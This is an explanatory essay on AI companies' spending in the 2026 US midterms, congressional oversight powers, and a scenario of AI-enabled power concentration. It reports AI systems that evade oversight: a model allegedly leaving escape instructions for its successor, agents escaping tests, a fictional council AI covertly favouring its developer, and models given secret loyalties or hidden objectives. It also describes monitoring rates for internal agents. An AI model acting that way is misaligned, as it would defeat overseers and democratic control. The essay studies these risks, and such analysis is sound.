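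Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) traces this approach to the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024 the crypto super PAC Fairshake spent $40 million on Ohio's Senate race, where Sherrod Brown, a critic of the industry, lost his seat. Elsewhere it supported friendly candidates from both parties. The approach depends partly on fear, since legislators who have watched a colleague lose may decide that regulating the industry is not worth the risk.

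Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who opposed the first federal preemption draft, founded Public First with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah. They wanted developers to disclose more and take stronger precautions, and they opposed blocking state laws. Public First's nonprofit arm raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Anthropic stipulated that its donations could not be spent on elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*), although Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own. Anthropic's donations can still increase campaign spending, because paying for the group's other work frees up other donors' money for campaigns.

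The contest was therefore partly between two companies that sell competing products. Anthropic had said that California's SB 53 mostly required what it already did, so similar federal rules would require little change from it and might burden a rival more. Its concern about safety could still be sincere. In races where both networks were active, voters who disliked AI companies' influence found AI money supporting both sides.

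### Alex Bores and New York's 12th district

Alex Bores, a member of New York's State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI. He previously worked at Palantir, a data-analysis company, and left over its contracts with the federal immigration enforcement agency, according to Maxwell School's *Ekbia Weighs In on the Rise in Election-Related Activities* (2026). In 2026 he sought the Democratic nomination for the 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, where the Democratic nominee can expect to win in November.

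Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores. Sledge found $21.3 million in federal records from the two networks combined, which leaves about $13 million for Public First. NDTV Profit puts Public First's spending at $15 million, and Fortune (2026) gives $19 million for all the super PACs that favoured AI safety rules. By any of these figures, Bores's supporters outspent Leading the Future by more than 50%.

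Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, who won 39% of the vote. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on new data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). After winning, he pledged to pursue the same AI regulation as Bores.

The attacks may have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of victory. Piper (2026) also wrote in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that Bores gained support after the attacks. But Public First was also spending heavily on him, so its advertisements could have contributed as much to his rise as the backlash did.

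Leading the Future spent $8 million, and one supporter of AI regulation replaced another, so it failed if its goal was to keep such supporters out of Congress. It may have done better if it wanted to warn other legislators against writing AI laws. That effect is hard to measure, because a legislator who heeded the warning would simply not introduce a bill. Public First did not get what it wanted either. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the trade group Chamber of Progress, told Fortune that Public First had hoped to say it had elected "a vocal AI regulation champion".

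Leading the Future also lost some of its donors because of the race. Brockman had given $25 million earlier in the year and planned to give another $25 million but backed out after strong objections from OpenAI's employees, according to NDTV Profit. Ron Conway, a venture capitalist and the group's only named Democratic funder, distanced himself from the group in October. OpenAI's employees, who had forced the board to take back Sam Altman in 2023, seem to have limited how another of the company's leaders used his own money in politics. Voters had no part in that decision, though their dislike of AI companies may have strengthened the employees' case.

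### Reconciling the spending totals

According to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, Leading the Future put most of its money into primaries, where it thought advertising did more to make a candidate known. Molly White, a writer who tracks technology companies' election spending, counts all AI super PACs together in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026).

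| Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $27.4 million | Leading the Future, primaries | UA.News |
| About $10 million | Leading the Future, general election | Stan |
| At least $54 million | Leading the Future, all midterm spending | NDTV Profit |
| More than $63 million | Public First, all midterm spending, by its own count | NDTV Profit |
| $79 million | All AI super PACs, for or against candidates for 68 seats in Congress | White |

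The two networks' totals add up to $117 million, well above White's figure for the whole industry. The main reason is probably that White counts only spending for or against particular candidates for Congress. Leading the Future, for example, also spent over $2 million on Florida's election for governor. By Sledge's figures, Public First spent only about $23 million directly in the congressional primaries, so much of its $63 million probably went to state races, issue advertisements, and grants to allied groups.

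Leading the Future's main committee had paid out $52.2 million by 14 October, but $47 million of that went to other committees, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028*. Adding those transfers to the other committees' advertising spending would count the same money twice. The network also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to an Intercept analysis cited in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

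Leading the Future's widely quoted figure of $140 million is less certain than these totals. In April the network said that it and its affiliates had raised that much, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), but NDTV Profit describes the money as "committed". The main committee had received about $76 million by mid-October.

### Why win rates mislead

In the first week of November, NDTV Profit counted wins for 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future (85%) and 10 of the 17 backed by Public First (59%). Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided, so its total could reach 43.

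Leading the Future's higher score does not show that it influenced more races, because a super PAC can raise its success rate by backing candidates who are certain to win. If it gave a little money to 40 such candidates, spent heavily in eight close races and lost all eight, it could truthfully claim a success rate of 83% without having changed any result. Fairshake, the crypto super PAC, claimed to have won about 92% of its races in 2026. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that it won all 74 races where its candidate was the clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

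A member who would have won a safe seat anyway may still be grateful for a donor's money, or may at least take the donor's call. NDTV Profit points out that such access is useful for blocking or weakening a bill, which is easier than passing one. But the donor cannot claim from such a win that voters chose its policy.

White counts a general election race as competitive if the Cook Political Report, an election forecaster, rates it a toss-up or only leaning to one side, and a primary as competitive if polls showed it was close. By that definition, 72% of crypto and AI money went to competitive races, which made up only 26% of the contests. The AI networks spent most of their share of this money in primaries. Sledge found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending up to late October had gone to contested general election races.

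In *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), White found that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs lost nine of the twelve competitive general election races that had a declared winner by the morning after the election. The super PACs spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. These figures reflect crypto spending much more than AI spending, because crypto groups spent over $64 million of the losing money on the Ohio race that returned Brown to the Senate. White's count also combines AI groups that opposed each other. Manny Rutinel, the architect of Colorado's AI law, won a House seat with Public First's support, a result that Leading the Future would probably not count as a win.

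Leading the Future's largest outlay on a competitive general election race was in South Carolina, where two committees linked to it spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Some of the winners the network supported may not advance its goals either. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, has called for federal guardrails on AI. Byron Donalds, whom it backed for governor of Florida, endorsed state AI rules that its funders oppose.

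Public First helped elect Rutinel and Scott Wiener, who wrote California's two frontier AI bills. Its Republican candidates did worse. Most of the Republicans either network supported in the closest races lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. This suggests that party mattered more in those races than which AI companies' allies paid for advertisements.

### Musk's $486 million

Elon Musk gave $486 million to candidates and committees in the midterms, about six times what all the AI super PACs spent on congressional races. The figure comes from filings reported in Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates* and replaces election-week estimates of about $445 million. Only two of the 40 candidates he backed with at least $100,000 won. He spent at least $215 million supporting Ken Paxton, who got less than 43% of the vote in the Senate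 race in Texas.

Musk's losses show that the owner of a frontier AI developer can outspend everyone else and still face a hostile Congress. Because he spent the money to elect Republicans, his losses don't measure voters' views on AI policy. His money may even have helped his opponents, since James Talarico, who beat Paxton, made it a campaign issue. Musk said afterwards that he would probably spend less if he could do it again. He may keep his influence without winning elections, because the government still depends on SpaceX.

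### What voters thought about AI

Two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's paraphrase. In March, an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters found that 57% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits and 34% thought the opposite, according to Newsmax's *Poll* (2026). Opinion may have hardened over the year, but the ten-point difference is not a reliable measure of that, because one poll asked about harm and the other about risks, and midterm voters differ from registered voters in general.

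The March poll also found that voters did not associate AI regulation with either party. When asked which party would handle AI better, 20% chose Republicans and 19% chose Democrats. Most of the rest said that neither was good or that both were about the same.

Data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, and most Republicans and most Democrats opposed a new one in their area. Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

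None of this shows that AI decided who controls Congress. Democrats gained at least 45 seats in the House and nine in the Senate, but the president's party usually loses seats in a midterm. CBS News put Trump's approval at 38%, and its exit poll found widespread anger about the cost of living and government corruption. The war with Iran was also unpopular. In the NBC exit poll, 44% of voters said they wanted their House vote to express opposition to Trump, according to Adevărul's *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump*. The pollsters also asked voters to choose the country's most important problem from six options, and 39% chose the economy. AI was not an option, so the results don't show how many voters would have chosen it.

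Graham might have lost South Carolina even without the argument about data centres, and Wiener would probably have won in San Francisco even without Public First. Primaries are better evidence because the candidates belong to the same party, so a national swing affects them equally. In the most expensive primary, both leading candidates supported regulating AI, so voters had little chance to reject regulation.

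### What the new Congress can do

Democratic committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas from 3 January 2027. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects their promises to investigate technology companies. Hakeem Jeffries, due to become Speaker of the House, promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of Nvidia and the Commerce Department after Jensen Huang got his job back. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wants AI companies' chief executives to testify under oath. Maggie Hassan, likely to chair the Senate's homeland security committee, has advertised for an adviser on AI security and safety, according to National Law Review's *Business Planning Regarding the Coming Congressional Investigations in 2027*.

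After the attack on Hugging Face, House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions, including whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints. *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the Democrats could ask the chief executives to testify but could not compel them to. Subpoena power would be a real change, because a committee could then demand the messages that OpenAI's staff exchanged on 27 June, when they decided to let the test continue.

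An executive who defied a subpoena might not be prosecuted, because Trump's Justice Department would decide whether to bring charges. Congress could go to court itself, but that would be slow. Companies still have more reason to comply than the administration does, since a public fight with Congress could alarm their investors. National Law Review's *Preparing for Congressional Oversight in the 120th Congress* suggests that investigators may turn to companies for this reason if the administration refuses to give them documents.

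A hearing can reveal a decision, but Congress would need a law to reverse it. Barrientos reports in *Big Tech CEOs Could Soon Be Forced to Testify Under Oath* that Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer are drafting a bill that would set minimum safety standards for advanced models and let the government intervene when a model fails its tests. Analysts expect Trump to veto any bill that he thinks would slow the release of models. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both houses, including at least 11 Senate Republicans even if every Democrat votes for the bill.

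Democrats could attach AI rules to a bill that Trump wants, such as the annual defence bill, so that he could block the rules only by vetoing the whole bill. This would probably work only for modest rules. Otherwise, a law he opposes may have to wait until his term ends in January 2029, two years after the new Congress meets. At the pace Epoch AI measured, the leading developer would change about 15 times in those two years.

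Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, warned supporters of regulation that no AI bill can pass without 60 votes in the Senate. But the federal law his group wants, which would override state laws, needs those votes too, as well as a majority in a House that Democrats will control. The election's most immediate effect may be to make it harder for Congress to override the laws in California, New York and Illinois without replacing them with something at least as strong.

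### What would show that voters had changed a company's conduct

To show that voters can constrain AI companies, the midterms would have to make a company do something it would not otherwise have done, such as delay a model, let an outside inspector stop a test or abandon a training run. Election victories or a contrite chief executive at a hearing would not be enough. Evidence would have to show that the company acted because of the vote or a resulting law or order. Timing alone would be weak evidence, since OpenAI delayed models and paused training several times in 2026 before anyone had voted. Internal documents would be stronger evidence, particularly if they showed that managers planned to go ahead until a new rule stopped them. The change would also have to survive the company's next attempt to weaken the rule.

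By early December, no frontier developer appeared to have changed how it trains, tests or releases models because of the midterms, but the new Congress had not yet met. Companies changed their political spending sooner. In October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, and OpenAI's president had already withdrawn his own second donation. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election and intends to spend again in 2028.

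Local votes on data centres could produce the first clear case of voters influencing an AI developer. They can stop or delay a project without action by Congress or the president, and developers need data centres to train larger models. Voters will have changed only the location if the company builds in the next county instead. But if so many places refuse that a developer has to postpone a training run for lack of computing capacity, voters will have altered one of its most important decisions, even if most of them were thinking about their electricity bills.

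## Whether these checks would hold if AI did most of a company's work

Many of the limits on AI companies so far have come from people the companies needed. OpenAI's employees forced its board to take back Sam Altman in 2023, and their objections later stopped Greg Brockman from making a second large political donation. Employees who resign can warn the public, and California's SB 53 protects employees who tell the state about dangers. A company that could do most of its work with AI would have fewer employees who could do these things.

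*Extreme power concentration*, an article by Rose Hadshar for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, follows that change at a fictional company, Apex AI. Hadshar also wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, a study of how a small group could use AI to seize power, with Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden. She calls the Apex story very stylised and says events could go many other ways, but it is specific enough for a reader to test each step.

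### Apex AI from 2029 to 2035

| Year | What happens | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | Apex's AI learns to do AI research as well as human scientists, and each generation quickly builds a better one | Nothing else, such as a shortage of chips or slow experiments, holds the research back |
| 2029 | Rivals, including Chinese ones, follow within months. The US government puts all American AI development under a classified Oversight Council, where Apex gets three of nine seats | Officials respond to a race by centralising, and let a company help supervise itself |
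| 2029 | Apex supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers | A lead of a few months is enough to win that role |
| 2032 | AI companies provide most federal tax revenue, unemployment rises, and only people connected to the council or the companies can use the best models | Businesses replace workers within about three years, and no open model closes the gap |
| 2032 | The president proposes to block Apex's merger with Paradox AI, which would give one company 60% of the computing behind American AI. The council's models predict economic collapse, and the proposal dies | The president has no independent forecast that he trusts as much |
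| 2032 | The council's AI systems subtly favour Apex | Auditors with weaker models cannot detect the bias |
| 2035 | The American economy has tripled while other countries have stagnated, and the two companies' systems draft and assess most of the council's proposals | Courts, journalists and voters never force a change of course |

Apex never stages a coup, and the president keeps the formal powers he has today. His government can sue to stop the merger, and he knows about the merger in time to do so. But the government never sues, because he doesn't know that the forecasts against blocking the merger come from systems that favour Apex.

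Some of these assumptions are much harder to believe than others. For the economy to triple in the six years from 2029, it would have to grow by about 20% a year. Every auditor, including any employed by other governments, would also have to miss the bias. If each of the seven steps had a 70% chance of following from the one before, there would be about an 8% chance of all seven happening.

Public control could fail even if some of the seven were absent. A government that got its revenue and advice from one company would struggle to discipline that company, even if the rest of the world kept growing. British ministers hesitated to restrain the East India Company even when it supplied only a modest part of the government's revenue.

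### Replacing the people who could refuse

The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs about 1.5 million. Hadshar argues that anyone who runs an organization that large has to convince many people that the work is good, or at least acceptable. With an AI workforce, a small group could do the same amount of work without having to persuade anyone.

If AI had been able to do 95% of the jobs held by OpenAI's 770 employees in 2023, that year's dispute at the company would have gone differently. About 38 people would still have mattered to its daily work, and the rest could have resigned without stopping it. Microsoft's offer to hire all the employees would have been worth little. The computing Microsoft supplied would have mattered more, because cutting it off would have stopped the AI that did most of the company's work.

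The directors would have gained most from this, since they already had the legal right to dismiss Altman. People who think the board was right to dismiss him may welcome that. But the directors would also have needed control of the AI systems. A dismissed chief executive who still held the passwords could have kept thousands of agents working for him while the board went to court.

At Meta or SpaceX the same change would strengthen the chief executive, who already has enough votes to replace the directors. Employees are among the few people inside those companies who can put pressure on him over a decision. So automation would favour whoever already had legal control and could also direct the AI systems, whether that was the board or an executive.

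Employees' leverage may rise before it falls. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the parts of a job that aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole job can go. Even if AI did 90% of the work instantly, the job would go only ten times faster, because people would still take as long as before to do the other 10%. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the constraint at Anthropic. A few dozen reviewers who walked out might now stop more work than several hundred programmers could have stopped in 2023. They would lose that power once the company trusted AI to review the code too.

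Soldiers can also refuse to support a coup. Ten soldiers carried one out in Ghana in 1981, but a force that small succeeds only if the rest of the army doesn't resist. Hadshar describes three ways a small group might take control of military AI instead. Officials could have systems trained to obey one leader rather than the law, a developer could build in a secret loyalty, or an attacker could hack many systems at once. Researchers have trained models with hidden objectives, though so far these have been basic and easy to detect. This is the most speculative part of her argument, because coups almost never happen in mature democracies and militaries have strong reasons to test their weapons.

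Developers could restore some of the lost protection by training models to refuse unlawful orders, but military customers may resist that. The D.C. Circuit upheld Claude's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain partly because Anthropic could train refusals into each new version. An officer cannot easily tell in advance whether a model that refuses to join a coup would also refuse a lawful order in battle. A company that controls the training can also train a model to stop refusing far more easily than it can change its employees' minds.

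### Secrecy, speed and dependence

Automation also makes a company's work harder to see from outside, because employees talk to friends, journalists and rival firms, while AI agents do so only by accident. A developer whose best model does research inside the company also has less need to sell it, so it can use the model internally for months while the public judges progress by older products. But agents can leave a fuller record than people do, so an inspector with access to every log might learn more about an automated company than about one run through conversations and meetings.

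Speed puts pressure on legislators in particular. If AI research moves at twice its old pace, a bill that takes two years to pass has to deal with four years' worth of change. Speed can also widen a lead. Suppose one developer starts four months ahead and doubles its pace while its rival does not. After a year it would be ahead by 16 months of progress at the old rate. If both doubled their pace, the lead would stay at four months of progress at the old rate. The danger of one dominant company therefore depends on whether automation helps the leader more than its followers.

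Hadshar's economic argument is that AI could weaken governments' motive to serve their citizens. Officials in a democracy have a duty to do so, but they also have a selfish reason, because healthy and contented workers produce more and pay more tax. About half of the world's output, some $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour. If much of that money went to AI companies instead, governments would rely on those companies for revenue and need workers' goodwill less. Elections could continue, but officials who angered the companies would risk their budgets.

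### How much AI research AI now does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, gives the most detailed figures from any developer. The figures use a scale that Epoch AI designed and Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*. It runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where AI works without human involvement. At level 4 AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

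Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. In more than 90% of the work, it did at least large parts of the task under closer direction. It had not reached level 5 in any area Anthropic measured. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the industry has no standard method for such ratings and that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to judge AI's work.

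Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any moment on its busiest internal platform. A monitoring system checked each action before it happened and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system reviewed transcripts afterwards and flagged one or two in every thousand, or roughly 100,000 a week. About 50 of those reached a human, so people read roughly one transcript in every one to two million. Anthropic's staff therefore already depend on software to know what most of its agents are doing, though reading so few transcripts may be a sensible use of their time.

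In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR tried to measure how much AI speeds up progress, which is different from how much of the work it does. Its researchers studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff from 12 August to 29 October, and published their findings a week later. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports their main estimate, that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

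METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but was very uncertain about that figure. If it is right, Anthropic would have moved only about 1.2 times as fast as before if it had not used AI.

| Measure | Estimate | Main reason for caution |
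|---|---|---|
| AI research that Claude leads | 26% | Anthropic rates itself, partly with AI |
| Pace of improvement, compared with before October 2025 | 1.9 times | The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and earlier progress may have been unusually slow |
| Share of the acceleration due to AI | About 80% | The evidence has several plausible readings |
| Employees' own estimate of their productivity | 12 times | Informal polls on Slack, which METR considered very weak evidence |

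Under Amdahl's law, the last figure could be consistent with the second. If 55% of the work ran twelve times faster and the rest did not speed up at all, the work as a whole would go about twice as fast. This is only an illustration, since employees may also have overestimated how much AI helps them.

Anthropic's earlier public estimates were lower. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the safety report on Claude Opus 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more, and a later one on Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models, three of which had finished training between July and October. Someone who looked only at released models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump with Mythos. This is good evidence that internal deployment can hide a company's progress from outsiders.

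KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* also reports that METR thought Anthropic's public risk report of August understated the acceleration. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the new findings show that Anthropic has crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. If she is right, it did so before the public could know.

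Anthropic deserves credit for inviting METR in, but it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the decision in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, and he accepted that leaving them out made METR's work harder to check. The risk of helping competitors go faster is a serious reason. Still, voters and legislators have to trust METR's judgment about evidence they cannot see, and METR could not have ordered Anthropic to change anything.

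So far the evidence supports the worry about secrecy better than the worry about staff. Anthropic's researchers still direct the work and use Claude mostly as an assistant, so a mass resignation would probably be a disaster for the company. That could change, as METR saw signs that fully autonomous AI contributions would soon play a larger role. It also found no evidence of a major obstacle to continued progress over the next twelve months, though it had little confidence in that forecast.

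### What could stop a company like Apex

Rivals might catch up. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares models by how often people prefer their answers, using a rating system adapted from chess. In March 2026 Anthropic led with 1,503 points and OpenAI was fourth with 1,481. With that gap, people would choose the leader's answer over OpenAI's about 53 times in 100. The lead has also changed often, which is some evidence against one company pulling ahead permanently. But the ratings cover only released models, and METR's data came from a single developer, so outsiders can't tell whether the gap between the companies' internal models is growing.

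The state would also still have its courts and the power to use force. Data centres are large and their locations are known, so officials can cut off their electricity or seize them. The Commerce Department's controls interrupted access to Fable 5 within three days of its announcement. In the Apex story, however, officials come to believe that stopping the company would ruin the country.

Developers also need chips. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each controlled item in the nuclear trade has between six and 59 manufacturers. Governments could therefore require developers to accept inspections in order to get chips, and eventually to get approval before each large training run. Belfield concedes that this leverage would weaken if better algorithms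 replaced computing power as the main source of progress. METR's finding that compute did not cause the recent acceleration is slight evidence of such a shift, although Anthropic still needs enormous amounts of compute.

Customers are a weaker restraint than they seem. A developer needs their money to pay for computing, but it could also earn money by using its best model to design its own products or trade on its own account. It might then sell the public an older version and earn more from the model it kept to itself.

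Anyone plotting to seize power would also have to trust their own AI. An executive whose agents had escaped from tests, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, would be reckless to rely on them in a plot against the government. Better ways to control AI would make it safer for everyone else, but they would also remove this deterrent.

Finally, AI may never become capable enough to do most of a company's work. In a survey of AI researchers that Hadshar cites, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but a 50% chance of all occupations being automated only by 2116. According to The Decoder, Anthropic considers three futures possible, including one in which progress stalls. In another, people still direct the work, but a company of 100 does what now takes 10,000 or even 100,000. This could happen without runaway improvement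 in AI, and it would still leave very few employees who could object.

Together, these replies make it unlikely that the full Apex story would happen on its timetable. They give much weaker reason to believe that employees will keep their leverage or that outsiders will know what a developer's best model can do.

### Whom each remedy would empower

Proposals to control such companies usually promise to reduce private power, but the power has to go to somebody.

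| Remedy | Who would gain power | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| A single government project | The president and the officials who run it | One group controls the best AI as well as the army |
| A project shared by allied governments and companies | The United States, its allies and the companies that take part | The country with the data centres dominates the others |
| Joint oversight by democracies | Several elected governments, while companies keep ownership | Agreement takes years, and one government can block it |
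| Competition law | Competition officials, judges and smaller developers | More rivals mean more pressure to hurry |
| Open models | Anyone with enough computing to run them | Nobody can withdraw a dangerous model |

Competition law would have helped in the Apex story, because blocking the merger would have kept Paradox as an independent source of AI and advice. It works poorly against a company that grows without buying others, and Standard Oil's history suggests that a case could last longer than the technology it concerns. Breaking up a developer would also create more companies racing to develop AI. Hadshar accepts that a sole developer would face less pressure to neglect safety, which is the best argument for tolerating some concentration.

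Open models would let a newspaper, a court or a small country check the answers it got from a company's AI. Terrorists and criminals would also get whatever help the models offered. As a compromise, Hadshar proposes sharing the best capabilities widely when that is safe, and otherwise with several trusted bodies, such as Congress and outside auditors. In the Apex story, this would have given the president's opponents a good enough model to help them question the council's forecasts. It would help only if the trusted bodies did not depend on Apex for the model and its updates.

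Belfield argues that a project led by the United States and its allies would be more legitimate and less open to misuse than one run by large companies or a single state. It would begin as a pilot and eventually absorb the remaining projects. Misusing the system would then require several governments to agree, but only if each had the power to stop it. An ally with no data centres of its own would depend on infrastructure that others control, as Ukraine does with Starlink. Hadshar suggests building some of the computing in other democracies, which would give them a veto that did not depend on others keeping a promise.

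In a September interview with CBS, quoted by Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the industry, Dario Amodei said that one government could abuse AI as easily as one company could. He suggested some form of joint governance by democratically elected governments, but was unsure about handing over the technology, and said it would be "the work of years". Obsolete objects that he also thinks extremely powerful AI could arrive within about a year, and that a democratic process would begin by asking the public whether anyone should build it. The objection about timing is hard to answer. Amodei could still be right about the danger of a single government, even though his proposal serves his own interests by leaving him in charge of Anthropic in the meantime.

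### Why nationalisation might concentrate power further

The case for nationalisation extends Pete Hegseth's argument against Anthropic that elected leaders, not technology executives, should decide. Few people would let a private company own nuclear weapons. A government that owned the only American project could slow it without worrying about domestic rivals and could better protect it from foreign spies.

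A company and a government can now restrain each other, as Anthropic and the Trump administration did in 2026. If the government owned the developer, no independent company could refuse to supply it or take it to court. Employees who reported wrongdoing could face prosecution for revealing secrets, and classification would keep most evidence from journalists and voters.

Nationalisation would also put the best AI and the means of force under the same leader. Hadshar warns that closer government oversight could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. Replacing civil servants and soldiers with AI would increase the risk from officials, because a president would no longer need their cooperation to carry out an unlawful order. The companies might also keep most of their influence. In the Apex story, Apex captures Project Fortress, a government project, by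 supplying the systems that officials rely on.

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) draws on constitutional ideas about separated powers to propose checks among people, the state, enterprises and AI systems. For a government project, separation could mean that Congress must renew its funding every year, judges can hear classified complaints from its staff, and an inspector the president cannot dismiss has access to its logs and best model. Congress would have to write these conditions into the law that created the project, because officials who already controlled the country's most capable AI would have little reason to accept them later.
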